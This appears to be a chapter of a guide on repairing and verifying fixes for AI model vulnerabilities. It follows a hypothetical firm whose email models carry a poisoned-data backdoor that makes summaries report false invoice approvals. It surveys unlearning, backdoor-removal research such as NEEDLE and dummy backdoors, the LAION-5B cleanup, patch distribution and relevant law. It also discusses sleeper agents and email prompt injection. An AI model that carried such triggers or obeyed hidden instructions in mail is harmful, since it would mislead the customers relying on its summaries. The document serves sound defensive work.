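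For a language model, a certificate could be based on exact output probabilities, like those used to test for memorised text. If a tester examines outputs that together account for 99.9% of the probability after a given prompt, and all are harmless, the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt cannot exceed 0.1%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks bounds that, like this one, hold with certainty, because bounds based on sampling hold only at a chosen level of confidence and need enormous samples when the probability is very small.

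In this example, the proof applies to only one prompt, one set of weights and one choice of sampling settings, and it holds only if the tester has judged every output correctly. Long answers make the calculation much harder because the probability is spread over a vast number of possible texts. Such a certificate could replace the 300 replays of the original email, but testers would still need to search for new emails because an attacker can change the prompt.

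### Keeping the tests

Dunmere should rerun its collected attacks whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, the tools or the sampling settings. Since Mail 3 still fails occasionally, the company can't require a perfect score. If the collection contains 500 attacks and each has a 1% chance of success, about five will succeed in a typical run, and a rule that allowed no successes would reject 99% of releases even if nothing had got worse. Ten or more successes would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so ten would be a reasonable threshold for investigating. However, a single success should stop the release if code is supposed to block that attack.

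A fixed collection of attacks gradually becomes less informative, because developers train new models on old attacks and a model can learn to recognise those without becoming better at resisting others. Dunmere should therefore keep some cases out of all training and record which ones it has used. It should also repeat the adaptive searches before each major release and whenever a much stronger attacking model becomes available, even if Mail 3 has not changed.

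## Removing poisoned data, backdoors and memorised content, and checking that they are gone

Mail 3 does not have the backdoor, but the planted documents are still in Business 2, and five other models derive from that dataset. Dunmere has to decide whether to rebuild these models or try to remove the backdoor from them.

### Deleting the data and training again

The most reliable repair is to delete the bad data, go back to a version of the model that was never trained on it, and repeat the training from there. For Dunmere, that version is the base model it downloaded, and fine-tuning it again on about 20,000 documents is a modest job. A developer with poisoned pretraining data has to restart pretraining from scratch, usually the most expensive part of building a model, unless it saved a copy of the model from before it was trained on the poisoned data.

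Retraining also requires the developer to know which data was bad. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that defenders often identify only some of the poison, and that the rest puts the trigger back into the new model. If a developer missed 250 of 1,000 planted documents, those would be enough for a simple backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues tested. Requests to delete personal data are easier in this respect, because the developer knows exactly which records to remove.

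### Sharded training

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to make retraining cheaper by limiting how far the influence of each example can spread:

1. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each.
2. Each model receives its shard in slices, and the developer saves a copy of the model before adding each new slice.
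3. When the system is in use, the models vote on the answer.
4. To delete an example, the developer goes back to the copy saved just before that example's slice and retrains only that one model.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of house-number pictures. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points.

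The advantage disappears when the bad examples are scattered. If Dunmere had divided Business 2 randomly into 20 shards, the 60 planted documents would have landed in about 19 of them. Keeping each website's documents together would have confined the damage to at most three shards. But voting works for labels, not summaries, because 20 models summarising the same email will rarely write the same sentence. Dunmere's customers would also have to run 20 models instead of one.

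### Unlearning without retraining

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. Because training involves randomness, the same data can produce many different models, so the formal definition compares probabilities and not two individual models. Let A be the training procedure, D the full dataset, F the data to forget and U the unlearning procedure. Bourtoule and colleagues require that for every set S of possible models,

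P[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] = P[A(D without F) ∈ S].

With exact unlearning, nobody can tell from the finished model whether the developer unlearned the data or never used it. Full retraining and sharded training both meet this definition. Approximate unlearning only comes close to it, but needs much less computing. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses the training objective on the unwanted data so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Developers often combine this with ordinary training on other data to protect the model's general abilities.

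Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight approximate unlearning methods under generous conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. The models were an image classifier and a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, used to judge whether film reviews were positive. No method matched retraining against every kind of poison.

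Some methods did well against particular attacks. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images, 2.5% of the training set, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on the clean images alone raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But the same method typically failed against poison that made the classifier mislabel a few chosen pictures. Overall accuracy was still high in those cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the failure. *MUBox* (2025) also finds that results vary greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

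Pawelczyk and colleagues tested an explanation on simpler models. Poisoned examples moved the weights much further than the same number of ordinary examples, and in a direction almost at right angles to the changes from clean data. More clean training therefore does little to reverse the shift. The models were small and the work is two years old, but in later experiments on larger language models, clean data alone was also a weak remedy for backdoors.

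### Removing a backdoor with a known trigger

Knowing the trigger makes removal much easier. The defender can insert it into ordinary training examples, keep the normal answers, and so teach the model to ignore it. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared this with a method of their own that edits the weights directly. It uses the model's activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while processing text:

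1. Run the model with and without the trigger, and average the activations at each layer, or stage of the calculation. The difference between the two averages gives a "backdoor direction".
2. Compare activations for refused and answered harmful requests in a similar way, to find four directions associated with refusal.
3. Change the weights in the middle and later layers so that they no longer add anything along the backdoor direction, but leave the refusal directions alone.
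4. Work through the layers in order, correcting any shift in refusal that the earlier edits caused.

The method has to protect refusal because the backdoor directions overlap with the refusal directions. In one test, deleting the backdoor direction without protecting refusal raised the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers by 14 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points for the full method.

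The team planted six backdoors in each of two models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. NEEDLE reduced the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen, with almost no loss of general ability. Fine-tuning on clean examples without the trigger left 69% and 65%. The comparison with trigger training is more interesting when split by what the backdoor does:

| Backdoor's effect | Success rate after NEEDLE | Success rate after training with the trigger |
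|---|---|---|
| Insults the user | 0.5–3% | 0–1% |
| Refuses ordinary requests | 0–15.5% | 0.5% |
| Inserts a secret key into code | 0% | 84–91.5% |

NEEDLE did worst on the backdoor that causes refusals, because it is designed to preserve refusal. Trigger training removed that backdoor almost completely but increased harmful answers by 12 to 19 percentage points. Trigger training may have failed on code because of the test setup more than the method itself. Kim and colleagues used coding prompts to find NEEDLE's backdoor direction but general instructions as the examples for trigger training, so the model had little practice at ignoring the trigger while writing code. If Dunmere tried trigger training on Mail 2, it should therefore put the trigger phrase in invoice footers rather than in miscellaneous text.

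### Checking what is left

Dunmere could test a repaired Mail 2 by putting the phrase in 300 unapproved invoices. If no summary reports an approval, the phrase probably works in fewer than 1% of similar invoices, by the rule of three. The test should also include parts of the phrase, misspellings and other positions in the email, but passing it would not show whether the model responds to a different trigger.

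The formal definition also suggests comparing the repaired model with one that never saw the data. A common version of this check is the membership test, which uses how well a model predicts an example to guess whether that example was in its training set. Passing it is only weak evidence that the data's influence is gone. Most of the methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested looked successful on a standard membership test, but a more sensitive test showed that none had completely removed the poison. For this second test, they added faint random noise to some training examples and recorded it. After unlearning, they checked whether the model's response to small changes in those examples still correlated with the recorded noise. The correlation would average zero in a model that had never seen the noise. Dunmere could prepare such a test for future datasets, but it is too late to do so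 for Business 2.

A model that gives the same answers as a clean one may still have knowledge that was supposed to be removed. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical, for Korean text as well as English. When they later trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned Korean much faster, because the imitation had suppressed its Korean without removing it.

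This is why repaired models are tested with light further training. Any model can learn a behaviour from enough examples, so the test compares how quickly the repaired model and a model that never had the behaviour learn it. Dunmere could train Mail 1 and the repaired Mail 2 on the same small batches of planted documents. If the repaired model started approving invoices after ten documents and Mail 1 needed 50, the repair would only have hidden the backdoor. Similar learning speeds would be good evidence of removal, although another training recipe might still bring the behaviour back.

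*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, 2025) reports that a leading unlearning method had appeared to remove hazardous abilities from a model, but fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to them restored most of them. Customers who run a model themselves could likewise revive a suppressed backdoor by accident while fine-tuning the model for their own work.

For memorised content, the equivalent check is an extraction test, and its result can depend on how the tester reads the model's output. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained two models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, on data about 400 invented people until the models had memorised each person's postcode, blood type, year of birth and social insurance number. They then applied five unlearning methods to a few of these facts.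 After one form of gradient ascent, DeepSeek-7B answered questions about the postcodes it was meant to forget with nonsense, so it received a perfect score for forgetting.

The team then looked at the probability the model gave to each possible next character. Gradient ascent had made the correct characters extremely unlikely, so the researchers picked the *least* likely letter or digit at each position. This recovered about 97% of the postcode characters, but the test covered only five people, so the figure should not be taken as a general rate. The same method did no better than chance on a model retrained without the facts, which is strong evidence that the unlearned model still contained those facts.

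Another method had taught the model to reply that it didn't know. When the researchers instead took the valid answer that the model rated most likely, the error score for years of birth fell from 82% to 3%. A fifth method, negative preference optimisation, was more resistant, though a wider search still came closer to the forgotten postcodes than random guessing did. Settings that made recovery difficult also tended to damage the model's other abilities. All these attempts used only the model's output probabilities, and the researchers expect stronger methods to recover more.

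Tests also need to vary their questions. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), several studies have extracted supposedly forgotten information by rephrasing or translating a question or adding a jailbreak. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), changing the order of multiple-choice options was sometimes enough. On one benchmark, unlearned models got 25% of their apparently forgotten questions right in every other order, compared with 6% for a retrained model. On a second benchmark the figures were 9% and 7%, so a retrained model is needed to tell supposedly forgotten knowledge from lucky guesses. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that tests must also check for the opposite failure, in which a model loses unrelated knowledge.

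Testers with access to the weights can also inspect the model's activations. After NEEDLE's edit, activations for prompts with and without the trigger became indistinguishable along the directions that Kim and colleagues examined. This confirms that the edit made the intended change, but it is weaker evidence that the trigger can't activate the backdoor in another way, because the edit was designed to remove the difference they measured.

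Inspecting a model's weights cannot prove that a developer left certain data out, because different datasets can produce the same model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows this and concludes that an auditor can check only the procedure that produced the weights. Dunmere's best proof of a clean rebuild would therefore be a signed record of the exact dataset, code and starting weights.

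### Training a fresh copy

Lee and colleagues also found a repair between unlearning and full retraining. They suppressed the unwanted ability in one model, then trained a second, starting from random weights, to imitate the first. The second model learned the wanted behaviour but relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the first, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never had it.

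Starting with random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old weights only partly:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise.

A larger α destroys more of the old model, which makes relearning harder but means more work to restore the useful abilities. β sets the strength of the noise. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, and used 60% to 80% as much computing. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted, whereas perfect filtering requires checking all of it.

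The main experiments removed abilities from small models (Korean, or multiplication and division) rather than backdoors. A model trained to imitate another might also copy its backdoor, as may have happened with Mail Lite.

### When nobody knows the trigger

Most of these repairs and checks depend on knowing what to look for. If Dunmere suspected a backdoor in its downloaded base model but didn't know the trigger, it could not run a trigger test, apply NEEDLE or teach the model to ignore the phrase. It would also have no clean version of the base model to compare against. A scanner might recover the trigger, but the scanners described earlier work best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and often miss subtler ones.

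Relying on later training to erase a backdoor is risky. The 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* showed that backdoors can survive standard safety training. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, most of them with eight planted backdoors. A short run of training on clean text did not weaken the backdoors.

Removing one backdoor, however, sometimes weakened others that the training had not targeted. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore a trigger for German also suppressed a trigger for French. The effect seems to depend on whether the two removals change the model's internal activity in similar ways. But two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", remained almost fully active after training removed other types.

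*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect to remove backdoors. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same purpose as the suspected one, then trains the model to ignore the known trigger. The team tested this on backdoors that made Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer harmful requests. The hidden triggers were a random string, Shakespearean language or an unusual sentence structure, while the dummy trigger was always the word "BadMagic". The attack success rate fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. On the Llama model, ordinary fine-tuning on refusals left the rate at 24–88%.

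These results are impressive, but the defender has to guess the attacker's purpose. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. The repair also lowered Mistral's helpfulness score from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10. The team did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it and built a backdoor that works differently inside the model.

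This method's success is also hard to verify in practice. The researchers could measure it because they had planted the hidden backdoors themselves. Defenders would see the dummy backdoor disappear but would have no direct way to find out whether the hidden one had gone too. If they can replace the base model, switching to one with a better-documented origin is probably safer than relying on a repair they can't test directly.

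### LAION-5B

The image dataset LAION-5B shows that a dataset is much easier to repair than the models trained on it. The non-profit LAION built it as a list of 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. He found this material partly by comparing the images' digital fingerprints with those of known illegal images.

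LAION (2024) says that report contained 1,008 suspect links. LAION withdrew the dataset immediately and asked everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It also complained that it had learned of the report from a journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

The cleaning took eight months. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied hashes of known illegal images and links, more than 16 million in all. LAION had computed hashes of the images in its dataset in early 2023 to protect users against poisoning, so it could find matches without opening any suspect links. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Stanford, and believes that many of the others no longer worked.

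In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B with about 5.5 billion links. Anyone who still has the old version can compare the two lists and delete whatever is missing from the new one. LAION also removed tens of millions of other links, so the comparison doesn't reveal which ones led to illegal images. The fix is well designed, but it covers only material that LAION's partner organisations knew about by July 2024.

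The new list did not change models already trained on the old one. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* names Stable Diffusion and Midjourney among the image generators that had used LAION's data. Their developers could retrain on clean data or try to alter the existing weights. Thiel's report includes recommendations for altering such models and recommendations for the sites that host them.

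Either repair would be unusually difficult to verify. A tester cannot ask an image generator for illegal pictures and count the results, because producing them may be a crime. Developers also downloaded the images at different times, as links stopped working, so two models trained on "LAION-5B" may have learned from different pictures. And a retrained model might still be able to produce abusive images by combining things it had learned from lawful ones, so testers need to check separately that the data and the ability are gone.

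### Dunmere's choice

Dunmere should retrain Mail 2 rather than edit it, even though it knows the trigger and could make the edit in an afternoon. Fine-tuning costs little at this scale, a clean starting point is available, and retraining from it would avoid any doubt about whether traces of the planted documents remain in the weights. Editing would make more sense if the poison had been in the base model and Dunmere could not replace that model.

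Dunmere has to clean the dataset first. If the three websites supplied 240 documents, including the 60 planted ones, Dunmere should delete all 240, because the attacker may have planted others with a different trigger. That removes only 1.2% of the dataset. The attacker may also have used a fourth website. Even if Dunmere checked a sample of 1,000 remaining documents and found nothing, nearly 60 planted ones could still be there, so it should read all 19,760. At a minute each, that would take about 330 hours, or two weeks for four people, which is reasonable for a product that handles other companies' invoices. A language model could help by marking every summary that includes a claim not found in its source.

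The company can then rebuild the affected models in order:

| Old model | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Mail 2 | Mail 4: the base model, fine-tuned on the cleaned Business 2 |
| Mail 2 Compact | A compressed copy of Mail 4 |
| Mail 2 Legal | Mail 4, trained further on contracts |
| Mail Lite | Its original base, trained on new summaries by Mail 4 |
| Sorter | A new classifier, trained on the cleaned Business 2 |

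Mail Lite and Sorter are on the list although Dunmere never established whether they were affected. Replacing them may well be less work than proving they are clean. Dunmere will also need to train Mail 4 to resist hidden instructions, as it did with Mail 3, and then run the same tests, because none of Mail 3's protection carries over to a different model.

Before releasing Mail 4, Dunmere should test it and Mail 1 with the phrase on the same 300 invoices. If Mail 4 reports false approvals and Mail 1 doesn't, some of the poison is still in the data. If Mail 4 reports none, Dunmere can mark the dataset as clean and the models on its own servers as fixed, but Mail 2 Compact has to stay open in the record until all four customers have replaced their copies.

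## Getting fixes to every copy, and the legal duties involved

Dunmere can install Mail 4 on its own servers in an afternoon. Mail 2 Compact is harder to replace because it runs on four customers' servers, and each customer has to install the new version. The backdoor still works on each customer's servers until that customer does.

### Hosted models and pinned versions

A company that hosts a model can change it for everyone at once, but many customers don't want that because they have adjusted their prompts and software to one version, and a new one may behave differently. CMS's *AI in every product*, a law firm's guide, warns that a provider's update can change a product's security assumptions overnight. Many providers therefore let customers pin a version, which keeps handling their requests until they switch or the provider retires it. If the provider fixes a vulnerability only in a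 newer model, pinned customers stay exposed.

Old versions of a model can stay available for years. Microsoft scheduled the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for retirement on 1 October 2026. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* lists February 2026 as the end of support for Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024. UT Dallas' *CometAI Deprecated Model List* labels Gemini 2.5 Pro "legacy", which means people at the university can still use it but should not choose it by default for new projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest of 13 models to hijack in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. These schedules don't show how many people were still using each version.

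Shorter overlaps get people off old versions sooner. Microsoft's government clouds typically offer one version of a model at a time, with 30 days of overlap when a new one arrives, so customers have only a month to test the replacement. A provider can also protect customers still pinned to the old version by putting a classifier in front of it, which doesn't change the model they have tested.

### Open-weight models and their derivatives

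Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Its developer can remove the file from Hugging Face, but this stops only new downloads from that page. People who already have the file keep it, and some will have uploaded copies elsewhere.

Repairing the original does not repair its derivatives either, because each has its own weights. Suppose one of Dunmere's four customers has trained Mail 2 Compact further on its own contracts. Installing the compressed copy of Mail 4 would discard that training, so the customer would have to repeat it on the new model and test the result. If the customer no longer has the training data, it may prefer to keep the faulty model. Dunmere also may not know that the derivative exists.

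Most of the flagged Hugging Face models mentioned earlier had no derivatives on record, but one had 50, so repairing it could mean up to 50 more repairs by people its developer has never met. Some derivatives may have lost the fault through later training, as Dunmere's contract model partly did, so owners need to test their models to find out whether they need fixing.

There is better evidence on how slowly fixes spread through ordinary software. Liu and colleagues found that few language-model repositories had accepted changes to address vulnerable packages. Replacing a model's weights is probably slower, because the new model may answer every request a little differently, so the customer has more to retest.

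### Ways to reach the remaining copies

Customers first need to know that a replacement comes from Dunmere. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard also known as EN 304 223, requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they release. But an attacker who took over Dunmere's download page could replace both the file and its hash. A digital signature is safer because making one requires a private key, which Dunmere can keep elsewhere.

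The installer should refuse versions that Dunmere has listed as faulty, even if their signatures are valid. Mail 2 Compact has a valid signature, so an attacker could send a customer the old file and present it as an update.

Dunmere then has to issue an advisory so that customers can check whether they are affected. For a model, the advisory should give the hashes of the affected weights, name the first fixed version, and warn that anything trained from the affected weights or on their outputs may have the same fault. Customers with derived models also need the trigger phrase to test those models.

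But publishing the phrase would tell attackers how to use the backdoor. The list of 60 planted documents that Dunmere wants to share with other developers would also reveal the phrase. Dunmere should send the phrase to the four customers privately, give them a short deadline to replace their copies, and then publish the list. A long delay would leave other developers unaware that they might have collected the same documents.

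Some customers will ask how long Dunmere will go on fixing a version. Harband and Roguski (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in Product Lifecycle Management*, describe OpenEoX, a developing standard for publishing such dates in a form that software can read. Cisco, IBM and Microsoft were among the companies that supported the project's white paper, according to OASIS Open's *OASIS Members Publish White Paper to Advance Global Framework* (2025). OpenEoX defines four dates:

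- general availability, when the product is first released;
- end of sales;
- end of security support, after which the vendor supplies no more security patches;
- end of life, when all support stops.

All four would suit a model as well as a program. The third matters most here, because people can keep using a model long after its developer stops fixing it. A related standard, Common Lifecycle Enumeration, is simpler and lets a single maintainer announce that a version has reached its end of life or that a project has a new name. Derivative models often get new names, so these announcements could help people recognise a model they already have. Harband and Roguski belong to the groups behind the two standards, and they do not report how many vendors use either.

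If a customer cannot upgrade, Dunmere can withdraw the old version and ask the customer to switch it off. It could also supply a small program that removes the phrase from incoming invoices. The program is only a mitigation, since a variant of the phrase might still work.

Finally, Dunmere has to watch for new attacks. On its own servers, it can search incoming mail for the phrase and check whether any summary reports an approval that the invoice doesn't support. If an email contains the phrase but produces no false approval, someone is still trying the attack. A false approval without the phrase could mean a second trigger exists. Dunmere can't see the mail on customers' servers, so it needs those customers to run the same checks and report what they find.

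### Recording a vulnerability that remains

Some vulnerabilities stay open because no complete fix exists. Suppose Dunmere trains Mail 4 to resist hidden instructions and gets the same test results as it did for Mail 3. Strangers' emails can still influence some replies, and Dunmere decides to release the feature anyway. Its record of that decision might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
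| Vulnerability | Hidden instructions in an email can change a reply |
| Reason it remains | Training reduces the problem but does not remove it; some requests need the email to determine the action |
| Evidence | 11 of 300 unfamiliar attacks succeeded; 4 of 10 informed attackers found a working attack |
| Owner | Head of product, who can switch the feature off |
| Compensating measures | No sending during summaries; replies go only to addresses the customer chose; the customer sees each reply before it goes |
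| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 |
| Reopen early if | An attack succeeds in real use; a compensating measure fails or changes; the assistant gets a new tool; a much stronger attacking model appears |

The owner should have the authority to act if the problem gets worse, for example by switching the feature off. A temporary exception can easily become permanent, so the decision needs an expiry date. On that date, the vulnerability goes back to the team as an open problem unless the owner renews the decision with new test results.

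The early reopening conditions matter because the evidence can become outdated even if the product stays the same. Kurakin and colleagues showed this by using a stronger attacker against Gemini 4 Argon.

Dunmere's customers bear most of this risk, so they need to know about it. When developers cannot resolve a threat, ETSI requires them to tell the organisations running the system, which must then tell their users. ETSI recommends that the message describe the risk and its possible effects and suggest what to do.

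### Rules in force and rules to come

Several laws now cover parts of this work, but some of the most relevant duties have not started. In December 2026 the position is:

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers of digital products | 11 September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | The same manufacturers | 11 December 2027 |
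| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EN 304 223 | Organisations that adopt it | Published December 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

### How far the Cyber Resilience Act reaches models

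The Cyber Resilience Act, on which the European Commission published guidance in July 2026, applies to hardware and software that users obtain and run themselves. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that it covers an app downloaded to a phone but not software that runs remotely and that the user only accesses. The Act therefore covers the copies of Mail 2 Compact on customers' servers but probably not Dunmere's hosted service, although both have the same backdoor.

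Remote processing that a covered product needs is an exception. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives two conditions: the manufacturer must have designed the remote system or be responsible for its development, and the product must lose one of its functions without it. If Dunmere sold a desktop app that could not summarise mail without the hosted model, that model would probably count as part of the app.

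It is less clear whether a file of weights is a product by itself. The Act defines software as consisting of computer code. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* explains this as machine code or source code, and weights are neither in the usual sense. Even if weights count as code, the publisher of a free model may have no duties, because people who share free, open-source code on public repositories are not placing it on the market.

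A company that builds the model into a product does have duties. According to the law firm CMS, anyone who integrates a model into a product and sells that product under their own name is its manufacturer. CMS also considers fine-tuning a strong sign that someone has substantially modified an existing product, which makes that person responsible as a manufacturer too. No court has confirmed this reading. The Commission may still publish guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the AI Act. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the July guidance is not binding but says the authorities will probably consult it.

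### What manufacturers have to do

The reporting duty already applies, including to products sold before it began. According to Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must notify a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency at the same time. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. The maximum fine for breaking the Act is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, according to CMS.

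If Dunmere sells Mail 2 Compact in the EU, this reporting period probably began with the customer's report of a false approval, because somebody had used the backdoor. Dunmere has found no sign that anyone exploited the mail leak, so this duty does not yet apply to it. The final report must describe the fix but does not have to include proof that it works.

From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to fix vulnerabilities without delay, provide free security updates and distribute them securely. *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, on cyberresilienceact.eu, reproduces the full list of requirements. Advisories must identify the affected product and explain the impact, the severity and the remedy. In justified cases, a manufacturer may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the patch, so Dunmere could keep its trigger phrase private for a while.

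Manufacturers must supply security updates separately from changes in functionality where technically feasible. This requirement is hard to apply to models. A code patch can change one function without affecting the rest, but retraining Mail 2 without the planted documents will also slightly change its other summaries. Dunmere would therefore have to argue that separation is not feasible.

The support period must be at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time. Under the detailed rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, buyers must be told the month and year in which support ends, and each security update must remain available for at least ten years or until support ends, whichever is later. Five years is long for a language model. The GPT-4o version on Microsoft's schedule lasted less than half that, although these rules usually wouldn't cover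 it because it is a hosted model.

After a substantial modification, manufacturers may fix only the latest version, provided that users can move to it for free and without extra costs to adapt their hardware and software. A customer who had to rebuild a derivative might argue that this condition was not met. Minor updates do not automatically start a new five-year period, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026).

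Manufacturers also have to pass fixes upstream. If Dunmere found a backdoor in its base model, it would have to report the backdoor to whoever maintains that model and share any code it had written to fix the problem. It would not have to trace the other companies that had built on the same model.

The Act comes closer than the other rules to requiring evidence that a fix works. Manufacturers must test their products regularly and keep reports of the tests they used to verify the product and their handling of vulnerabilities. Orrick adds that manufacturers cannot just repeat the same tests, but must also review whether new threats call for new ones. Replaying an old attack once would therefore be weak evidence in a model's file.

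But the Act doesn't set a number of trials or an acceptable success rate, and it doesn't require an adaptive attack. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, and the authorities see the file only if they ask. An inspector who didn't know the limits of such tests might accept 300 clean replays of one email as proof.

The Act also limits which risks a company can accept. ETSI's standard allows an organisation running an AI system to weigh the cost of a control and its own tolerance for risk. Orrick reports that the Commission does not accept either as a basis for a manufacturer's decision under the Act. If the available measures cannot reduce a risk enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design or purpose. An owner's signature on Dunmere's record would therefore not be enough, and the record would have to show that the compensating measures are sufficient.

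The rule that products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities is harder to meet, because Dunmere knows that some hidden instructions still work on Mail 4. Few assistants that read strangers' text could pass if the authorities assessed only the model, but if they assessed the whole product, limits on what the assistant can send and to whom might be enough.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

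Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components or adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a model fail), as well as attacks on confidentiality.

These duties do not apply yet. The July 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for those that are part of certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If retraining a model counted as a significant change, the owner of an old system would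 have a reason to put off repairs that require it. An ordinary email assistant like Dunmere's would probably not be high-risk.

If a high-risk product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, and its declaration of conformity shows the necessary level of protection, it will satisfy the cybersecurity rules in Article 15 of the AI Act. Article 15 requires effective measures but does not specify a test for each repair. Providers will also have to keep monitoring their systems after sale. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Commission must publish guidance and a template for this monitoring by 2 September 2027, and these could include retests.

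### EN 304 223

ETSI's standard covers models directly, whether or not they are high-risk, but it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It requires developers to provide security updates "where possible" and to have plans for cases where they can't. That wording is realistic for learned faults, though a developer could use it to excuse skipping a repair that is merely expensive.

The standard's testing rules are stricter before release than after a repair. Developers must test every model they release to operators or users, but the standard only recommends that they treat a major update as a new version and test it again. A retrained model is arguably a new release, which would make testing mandatory. Even then, the standard does not specify what the test has to show, and it recommends independent testers without requiring them.

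### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws cover developers of the most powerful models, so none would apply to Dunmere. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York will allow only 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

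An incident triggers these reporting rules, so a serious vulnerability that someone finds and fixes before it causes harm may never appear in a report. The rules also require notice of what happened, but not test results for the fix.

Illinois goes further and is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could check whether a developer had retested its fixes if the developer's own framework promised such tests, but would have much less to check otherwise.
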